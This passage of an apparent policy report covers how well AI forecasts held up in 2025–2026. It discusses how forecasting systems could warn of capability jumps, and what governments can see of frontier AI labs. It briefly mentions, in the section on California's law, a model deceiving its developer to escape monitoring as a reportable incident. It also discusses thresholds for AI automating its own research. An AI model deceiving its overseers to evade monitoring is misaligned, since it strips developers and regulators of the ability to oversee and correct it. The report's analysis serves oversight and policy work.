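The miss on biological and related risks is the most worrying. Many forecasters doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, and they were probably right. But OpenAI's "high" level also covered models that could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known kind of weapon, and forecasters didn't expect that. A fourth question, on whether models' persuasive abilities would become more dangerous, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

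### The forecasts for 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that regularly answers questions about AI. It includes 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel that August. His forecasts were bolder than most but still far too low on several benchmarks, as he acknowledged in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The table compares some of his forecasts with those of other groups.

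| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd, August 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
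| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected a score of 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, so his forecast for that benchmark was off by more than three years. Traders in Manifold's small play-money market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* were also too cautious. They put the chance at 29 percent in December 2024 and only 35 percent in April 2026, five months before the 94 percent score.

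The mathematics forecast in the last row came from more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, so knowledge of the field doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In an earlier survey, in mid-2022, AI researchers expected that AI wouldn't be able to write a school history essay for years (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025), but ChatGPT appeared a few months later.

Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had thought AI might still be far from having new mathematical ideas even after it mastered hard problems with known answers.

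The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 show how fast a forecast can go out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR announced a result of 3.1 hours.

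The experts' answers also implied a slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert's date was 2030. The superforecasters, who had been more cautious than the experts in 2022, chose an earlier date, 2028, which is closer to what their own forecast for 2026 implied.

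Superforecasters were too cautious about AI progress in their own field, though. In February 2026, they expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, in 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Experts expected this in 2030 and the public in 2033. By July, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

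### Why did they expect slower progress?

Several forecasters have examined their own mistakes. One of the two main reasons Todd gives for his is that he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and it would have worked if progress had slowed again, but it guarantees a low forecast whenever the faster trend continues.

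Todd's second mistake was to measure progress on benchmarks in percentage points. If a score rose from 2 to 4 percent, he would expect a similar advance to take a system from 10 to 12 percent. He came to think that, at the bottom of the scale, the equivalent step is another doubling, from 10 to 20 percent. The rule has to break down near the top, since a score of 60 percent can't double, but it helps explain why AI systems can do badly on a benchmark for a long time and then master it within a year or two.

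Steinhardt published the reasoning behind his forecast for MATH in 2023, so he could check it later. He had listed several possible improvements, such as larger models and better prompting, and assumed that only some would arrive, but most did. He had also forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. The outcome still fell near the middle of his distribution because he had left plenty of room for surprises.

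Adding up known causes in this way will usually give too low a figure in a field where thousands of researchers are looking for new ones. This may be one reason trend lines do well. Extending a trend includes the average contribution of discoveries that nobody predicted, as long as researchers keep making them at the same rate.

Outdated data also contributed to the error. The AI Digest survey gave participants a starting revenue figure based partly on August numbers, but revenue had grown considerably by December. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

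### When forecasters expected too much

The bold forecasts that receive the most publicity have often been wrong in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had given final verdicts on five prominent predictions by September 2026, and judged that four had failed. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The site deliberately picks attention-grabbing claims, so its list isn't a fair sample of forecasts. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expect within six months tends to happen in six to eighteen months.

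*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario that ends with AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its figures for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that reality had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. In the scenario, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reached 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

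*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought single most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so events could be expected to move somewhat more slowly than the scenario. Still, it was closer to what happened than most expert forecasts were, even though many readers had dismissed it as extreme.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have a mixed record. Forecasters underestimated revenue in both 2025 and 2026. They also underestimated AI's use at work. Most respondents to the expert panel's survey expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. According to Todd, forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated how much Americans would worry about technology.

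Money and use, which depend fairly directly on what AI can do, tended to exceed the forecasts, while public opinion moved less than forecasters expected. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sees the same division in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, but most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly shape how AI develops, so a good record of predicting benchmarks will matter less.

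People who are good at predicting what a model will be able to do may be poor at predicting how a government, a company or a criminal will use it, so a warning system has reason to treat these as separate questions.

### How far apart were the forecasts of late 2026?

Surveys of AI researchers have shifted steadily towards earlier dates for human-level AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also moved towards earlier dates, but more slowly. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median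 expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

The question will resolve when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so it is partly a forecast of the panel's own opinions. In a similar earlier question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute at first presented as the experts' estimate of the chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate would still answer 25 percent if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

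The *AI 2027* group reached a very different view in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

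They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as a system so capable that a company would do better with it alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The two groups' forecasts differ by more than a decade. The expert panel's median forecasts were an 80 percent chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039. Together these imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap exists because the panel answered before the METR report and before AI solved hard open problems in mathematics, and part comes from the panel's requirements on cost and on agreement among its members. But these factors can't account for most of it.

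The earlier date depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up had been as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. As recently as August, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported hardly any change in its timelines. But in its answers on METR's task lengths, the panel expected a slowdown that had not begun, and its members' earlier benchmark forecasts were mostly too low.

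Officials can test the more alarming forecast without deciding which group is right about 2050, because it predicts a superhuman AI researcher within about a year. If none appears by then, the forecast will have failed publicly. But if the forecast is right, officials who wait to find out will lose all the time that a warning is supposed to give them.

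## What would a forecasting system have to ask to warn of a jump in AI capability?

A minister may worry that AI will soon help criminals attack hospitals, but forecasters can't be scored on that worry until someone turns it into questions with deadlines and judges. A sensible first step is to work out how long a response would take. If hospitals need nine months to replace their most vulnerable software, a forecast about next month comes too late, so the questions should cover events at least nine months away.

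The question writer then works backwards from the harm. To attack hospitals in this way, a criminal group would need a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software. It would also need access to that model, which it could get if the safeguards on a commercial model failed or if someone published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Each step can become a question, and a "yes" to an early question warns that the later steps may follow.

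### Two ways to define a jump

A jump can be a rise well above the recent trend. To ask about one, a question writer has to choose a measure, a baseline period and a margin, and the answer can depend on all three. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of the record on each of four measures, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, and repeated the test as the record grew. On three measures, a single straight line did worse than separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and all other models. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

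On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend. Still, two forecasters asked whether "AI progress" had accelerated over the same period could have given opposite answers and both been right, depending on the measure they used.

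A jump can also mean crossing a named threshold, and AI companies have already defined some. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for weapons and for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

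| Area | Company | A model crosses the threshold if it could |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| New biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
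| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |

Anthropic would also consider its AI research threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled, probably because of automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. If models normally become 9 times better by some measure in a year, a doubled pace would make them 81 times better (9 × 9). The normal pace is the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much to its research.

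METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which is right at Anthropic's own threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. The range around the estimate runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so two honest judges could read the same evidence and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

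Anthropic admits that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the tests that will decide such cases. A framework's wording can change too. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

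A question about whether Astra would be rated Critical by the end of August would therefore have resolved as "no", while one that also counted "cannot rule out" would have resolved as "yes". The broader wording is better for warning, because OpenAI tightened its security and paused some work on Astra as soon as it could no longer rule the level out. The question should also quote the threshold as it stood on a given date, so that a company can't change the answer by editing its rules.

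### Three model questions

For AI research, the organisers could ask, "Will the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by at least twice as many points in 2027 as it did per year, on average, in 2025 and 2026?" The index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. The organisers would count models released by 31 December 2027, using the scores on Epoch AI's website a month later. If Epoch AI changed the scale, they would use the new one for all three years. If it stopped publishing the index, they would void the question.

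This question is easy to settle and tests part of Anthropic's definition, but it leaves out why progress sped up and any models that companies use internally and haven't released. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found was concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so the question might also miss a jump in another area, such as persuasion. The answer would arrive only in early 2028, so a government would have to take its warning from changes in the forecasts during 2027.

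On cybersecurity, a forecasting system could ask, "Will a British or American government testing body report by 31 December 2027 that a model with downloadable weights has, without human help, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in at least three well-protected systems?" The organisers would list the eligible systems in advance, such as current versions of certain browsers and operating systems. The report would have to be public and name the model.

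This question asks about access as well as ability because a company can monitor its own service but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. However, it would resolve as "no" even after a jump if a testing body didn't examine the right model or kept an alarming result secret. The wording also doesn't cover criminals stealing the weights of a commercial model.

On biology, the system could ask, "Will a randomised trial that starts in 2027 and reports by 30 June 2028 find that people with a science degree but no laboratory experience complete harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work at least twice as often with an AI model as with the internet alone?" The trial would need at least 100 participants, a statistically significant result, and tasks that independent biologists had approved beforehand. If no such trial reported in time, the organisers would void the question, because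 the missing result would not show that the models were safe.

A trial of beginners is relevant to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, but it wouldn't show whether AI could help a well-funded team design a new weapon. Such a trial is also slow. If participants used a model from early 2027, developers could have replaced it several times by the time the results came out.

### Clusters and conditions

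No single question fully covers a worry, so a warning system should ask several about each one. The most useful questions are those whose answers would be very different if a jump were coming. "Will a major company release a new model by June?" is useless, because the answer is almost certainly "yes" either way.

Suppose forecasters give a dangerous cyber jump a 5 percent chance. They pick an early sign, such as a big rise in the flaws that AI tools find in a widely used browser, and judge that it has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the jump is coming and a 15 percent chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, the odds of a jump are multiplied by 60 ÷ 15, or 4, and the chance rises to about 17 percent. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 46 percent, but only if it were separate evidence. If both signs appeared because one company had spent heavily on finding bugs that month,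 the forecast should stay at 17 percent.

Conditional questions connect an early sign to a later danger. For example, forecasters might give a 30 percent chance that the Epoch index rises at double speed in 2027. If it does, they give a 40 percent chance that a downloadable model will cross the cyber threshold by the end of 2028, and if it doesn't, a 10 percent chance. The overall chance of crossing the threshold is then 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10, or 19 percent. A government can decide in advance what it would do if the chance rose to 40 percent, rather than starting that discussion when the index result arrives.

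As with ACE's conditional questions, these forecasts don't show that slowing the index would reduce the danger. Organisers would also need many such pairs to judge the forecasters, since they can score only one forecast in each.

### Which indicators move first?

The earliest indicator is probably computing power, because a developer needs chips and electricity before it can train a larger model. The price of computing may also be a useful indicator. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that prices might have been rising in 2026, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

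But computing power is a poor guide to when a jump will come. gw (2026), a forum user, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), then fixed the problem and within months applied the research it had accumulated. If gw is right, anyone watching only OpenAI's chips would have warned of a jump too early and might have stopped expecting one by the time it came.

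Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changes later but is closer to what the model can do. Pachocki (2026) published figures for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

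By early December researchers still didn't agree on what the break meant. gw attributes it to OpenAI catching up on delayed work, in which case the fast pace shouldn't last. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes how METR researchers tried to explain why neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model could improve greatly at predicting the next word without improving as much at long tasks.

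Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Epoch AI links the acceleration of 2024 partly to heavier use of that stage. Also, only the developer knows the loss until it chooses to publish it. OpenAI published its figures nine months after the break, so outsiders lost most of the warning they could have had.

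METR needs access to a finished model to measure the length of the tasks it can complete. In January 2026, when the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that it had already reached about 12 hours by early March, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. At the long-run pace of slightly less than two doublings a year, that gap equals about two years of progress, so even a large jump could be hard to distinguish from noise. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

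Benchmark indices are less noisy because they combine many tests, but a new trend takes time to confirm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Epoch AI published a fuller comparison of possible trends two years later.

| Indicator | Earliest sign | Evidence from 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Prices possibly rising | Poor guide to when a jump will come |
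| Pretraining loss | During training | OpenAI's fell seven times faster | Usually secret; leaves out later training |
| Task length | When testers get the model | From about 5 to 12 hours in under three months | Very wide margin of error |
| Benchmark index | After many test results | No break to match the one in OpenAI's loss | Slow to confirm a new trend |

A jump at one company may be an early sign of a jump at another. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. He suspects that both companies benefited from the same training method, about a year apart. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI that helps with research. If nostalgebraist is right, each company gets one boost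 and then progresses along a new straight line, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep accelerating. A warning system should therefore follow companies separately and ask which pattern the next few models will fit.

### How often will an alarm be right?

Any alarm based on these indicators will sometimes be false. Suppose a jump has a 5 percent chance in any quarter, and a warning system sounds an alarm before 80 percent of jumps but also in 10 percent of quiet quarters. In 1,000 quarters there would be about 50 jumps, and 40 of them would follow an alarm. The 950 quiet quarters would produce 95 false alarms. With 40 of the 135 alarms genuine, an alarm would mean about a 30 percent chance of a jump.

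Someone who hears that a system catches 80 percent of jumps may expect its alarms to be right 80 percent of the time, and stop trusting it after two or three false alarms. The table shows what would change the figure.

| Warning system | Chance of a jump after an alarm | Chance of a jump without one |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 1.2% |
| Catches every jump | 34% | 0% |
| Half as many false alarms | 46% | 1.1% |
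| Jumps four times as common | 67% | 5.3% |

Halving the number of false alarms does much more to make an alarm believable than catching every jump does. How often jumps happen (the base rate) matters even more, but nobody knows this for AI. Two officials who agree on how good a system is can still disagree about whether to believe its alarm, because one thinks jumps are rare and the other expects one every year or so.

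### When should a government act?

An alarm that is probably false can still justify action. The ambassador's decision about evacuating an embassy followed a general rule, which meteorologists call the cost-loss rule: act when

probability of the event > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would avoid.

Suppose emergency protection for hospitals costs $1 billion a quarter and would avoid $20 billion of damage if a jump came. A 5 percent chance of a jump that quarter is then enough to justify the spending. If the chance is 30 percent after an alarm, the government should clearly act.

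With a base rate of 5 percent, protecting hospitals every quarter would cost $1 billion a quarter, and never protecting them would result in an average of $1 billion a quarter in damage. If the government protected them only after an alarm, it would spend an average of $135 million a quarter on protection and lose an average of $200 million to jumps that came without warning. The total of $335 million is about a third of the cost of either fixed policy, even though 70 percent of the alarms are false.

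The alarm is useful only for some measures, though. If a measure costs a thousandth of the loss it would avoid, it is worth taking all the time, because the chance of a jump is 1.2 percent even without an alarm. A measure that costs half the loss isn't worth taking even after an alarm, when the chance is 30 percent. The system can change decisions only about measures that cost between 1.2 and 30 percent of the loss, so its designers should find out what those measures are before they write any questions.

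The rule assumes that the probability is well calibrated and that the response works in time. If hospitals could finish only half the work before the attack, and so avoided only half the damage, the threshold would double to 10 percent. The cost also has to include the harm a false alarm does to the next warning. And the rule treats a loss of $20 billion as exactly twenty times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. That makes sense for a rich government, but the threshold should be lower for a catastrophe from which a country might never recover.

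The rule also ignores the option of waiting. If a week's delay would bring much better evidence and do little harm, a government might reasonably wait even at 30 percent. The danger is that it keeps waiting. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue against plans that depend on a clear sign of impending conflict. With Astra, OpenAI acted before it had a clear sign, tightening security 25 days before it announced that the model met the threshold.

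### Scoring a warning

An average Brier score is a poor measure of whether a system would warn of a jump in AI capability. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions, each open for 90 days, and only one concerns a jump, which happens on the last day. Dora raises her forecast for the jump from 5 to 50 percent 60 days before it happens, while Eli does so only five days before. Dora has given the government two months to prepare and Eli less than a week. But with daily scoring on the 0-to-1 scale, Dora's average over the whole tournament is only 0.004 better if they score the same on the other 99 questions. If Eli instead scores 0.150 on those questions and Dora scores 0.154, their overall averages are almost the same.

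A warning system needs a second set of measures. Its organisers could define an alarm beforehand as a forecast that stays above 20 percent for a week, and count it as useful if it comes at least 90 days before the jump, because the response takes that long. They would then report how many jumps came with enough notice, how long the notice was, and how many alarms were false. An alarm would lapse and count as false after six months without a jump, so that a forecaster couldn't sound one permanently and claim years of notice.

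The next table compares three imaginary forecasting systems over ten years in which AI capability jumps twice. It assumes that the government spends $1 billion on every alarm, and that each jump costs $20 billion unless an alarm comes at least 90 days before it.

| System | Jumps with enough notice | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sounds an alarm | 0 of 2 | 0 | $40 billion |
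| Sounds an alarm two weeks before each jump | 0 of 2 | 1 | $43 billion |
| Sounds an alarm four months before one jump and misses the other | 1 of 2 | 4 | $25 billion |

The system that spots both jumps is the most expensive, because its alarms make the government spend money too late to help. The cheapest system misses one of the two jumps and is wrong four times out of five. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the habit of classing every warning as a success or a failure, and these cases show why counting hits and misses isn't enough.

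However, organisers shouldn't pay individual forecasters by lead time, because a forecaster who earned more for early alarms would exaggerate small risks. The Brier score gives people a reason to report what they believe, so it should remain the basis for rewards and for weighting forecasts. Organisers should use lead time and false alarms to judge the system as a whole.

Two jumps are also far too few to judge a forecasting system, since a system that catches only half of all jumps would catch both a quarter of the time. Organisers could practise on smaller events, such as benchmark records far above the trend or the first model to reach a lower risk level. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding to its policy for AI research, and these would help forecasters too. But a system tuned to small jumps might miss a large one with a different cause.

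### The questions nobody asked

A common objection to forecasting tournaments is that the worst surprises are the ones nobody thought to ask about. A tournament produces no probability for a danger that its questions don't cover. American officials had thought about a Japanese attack before Pearl Harbor, but an AI system might do harm in a way that no question writer has imagined.

Forecasters badly underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark in 2022 and on cybersecurity contests in 2025, even though somebody had asked the right question in both cases. These failures are poor evidence against the objection that nobody will ask the right question, because only the questions that people ask leave a record. Nobody has a list of the jumps that no tournament covered.

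Organisers could measure how many important developments their questions cover. At the end of each year, a panel that had no part in writing the questions could name the ten most important developments in AI, and the organisers could count how many had been the subject of an open question six months before they happened. If only five had, the questions would have missed half of the important developments, however accurate the forecasts were.

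The organisers could reduce that share with broad questions. The question about the Epoch index doesn't require anyone to guess which skill will improve. Another could ask whether a major developer will add a new category of danger to its safety framework within a year. Officials would learn from a high forecast that informed people expected a new kind of threat, and the forecasters might name it in their written reasons. Organisers could also pay people who test or use the newest models to suggest questions, with a bonus if the forecasts on those questions later moved a lot.

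These remedies are only partial. A government that received a broad alarm would know to pay attention but not whether to protect hospitals or laboratories, and analysts would still have to work out what had changed.

The gap in coverage also affects how much the absence of an alarm should reassure officials. If the system in the earlier example covers only half of all jumps, it catches 40 percent of them instead of 80. The chance of a jump in a quarter without an alarm then rises from 1.2 to 3.4 percent. That is still below the 5 percent at which the government would protect its hospitals, but it justifies any measure that costs less than about a thirtieth of the loss it would prevent.

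## What can governments see of frontier AI, and what have they said?

Most early indicators of a jump in AI capabilities start as private company records. A satellite can photograph an army gathering near a border, and a pollster can ask voters how they will vote, but an AI company can train a model, test it and use it for its own research before anyone outside knows it exists. A few companies hold the best evidence about frontier AI (the most advanced models), including evidence about models they haven't released.

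The most advanced AI models are American. This makes them harder for American intelligence agencies to monitor, because the agencies mainly collect information on foreigners. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, tightly limits what they may collect on American companies. They have much more freedom to spy on laboratories in China.

### A figure only the company could calculate

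In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. No outsider could have calculated this, because it depends on internal records of who did what. Benchmark scores and computing power would not have revealed it.

Anthropic's two figures fit many paths. If the share was 1 percent in February and its odds grew by the same factor every month, the monthly figures would have been about 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 16 and 26 percent. An official who received them every month would have seen a sixfold rise by May, four months before Anthropic published anything. At the same pace, the share would pass half in October. Two data points can't support that projection, but if it was right, officials who first read the figures in September had about a month before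 AI was leading most of the work.

The estimate also has weaknesses. Anthropic's own models rated the work, somebody had to decide what counts as "leading" a project, and the company may benefit from seeming to be ahead. An inspector would need access to the records, but could then check the estimate with fairly little work. If she examined 200 randomly chosen pieces of work and found that Claude had led 26 percent of them, the true share would probably lie between 20 and 32 percent, which is precise enough to rule out 1 percent.

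### How the information reaches governments

Testing agreements give officials their most direct view of frontier AI. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous capabilities. In August 2024 CAISI, under its earlier name, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That autumn both bodies tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, so officials could see results before the release. The two bodies published their findings four weeks after the release, on 19 November.

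A test just before release can still come late. If a company has already used a model internally for three months, the model could have sped up the company's research, or someone could have stolen a copy, before any official knew what the model could do. The company also decides which models to submit and when.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers some of this earlier period. Its strictest rules apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering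 them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

A lot can change in three months at the pace of 2026. On the hypothetical path above, the share of AI-led research would have risen from 3 to 16 percent between April and July. The summaries also cover risk assessments, so a company could comply without reporting a figure like Anthropic's. They go to a state emergency office, which is allowed but not required to pass incident reports to the federal government.

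The European Union's AI Act gives earlier notice of a model's size than of its abilities. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training. So many models now pass that mark that a notification reveals little by itself. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice must also give the Commission a report on a model's risks, but only by the time they put the model on the European market. They may never have to report on a model they use only for their own research.

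American federal policy relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" in the name refers to AI in general. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, which include monitoring what their models can do, and to hire independent auditors to check whether the controls work.

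Such audits could produce the kind of evidence a warning system needs. But a committee of each company's own board will evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Officials would learn what the auditors found only if the company told them. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law, and President Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

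Companies also publish a good deal by choice, sometimes quickly. OpenAI, for example, announced that it couldn't rule out its highest level of cyber risk for a model it had not yet released. But after a sharp break in its pretraining progress, OpenAI took nine months to publish the figures that showed it. An official who relies on such reports can't tell whether a month without one means that nothing happened.

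Employees might fill that gap. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that companies have substantial private information about their systems' capabilities and risks but only weak obligations to share it with governments. California's law now protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a sudden improvement while training a model may not qualify, and may also have nothing to report, because such an improvement isn't misconduct.

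Governments have to rely on spying and whatever foreign laboratories publish to learn about those laboratories' work. Many Chinese developers offer models with downloadable weights, which testers can examine without an agreement, but only after release. Spies might learn of an unreleased model or a large purchase of chips. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) relays a Washington Post report from December that the CIA has been briefing leading American companies on China's AI work. The briefings are meant to help the companies keep their lead and appear to break with a long-standing policy against giving foreign trade secrets to American firms.

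If the companies answer questions at these briefings, the CIA may benefit too. Even if an analyst learns what a secret Chinese model can do, she can't judge how far behind it is without knowing what the best unreleased American models can do. A presidential memo in June 2026 called for deeper partnerships between security agencies and AI companies, and told the agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

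| Channel | What officials learn | When they learn it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | What a finished model can do | Often shortly before release | The company chooses the model and the date |
| California's law | Risks of internal use; serious incidents | Every three months by default; within 15 days or 24 hours | Summaries go to a state office |
| EU AI Act | Size of training; risks of the model | Within two weeks; by the European release | Little about models used only internally |
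| White House accord | Possibly what auditors found | If the company passes it on | Voluntary; boards evaluate the reports |
| Companies' own reports | Whatever the company publishes | From days to many months | Silence is hard to interpret |
| Whistleblowers | What a company conceals | Unpredictable | Legal protection covers few staff |
| Intelligence abroad | Foreign plans, chips and perhaps models | Unpredictable | Hard to compare with secret American models |

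### Could company staff be the forecasters?

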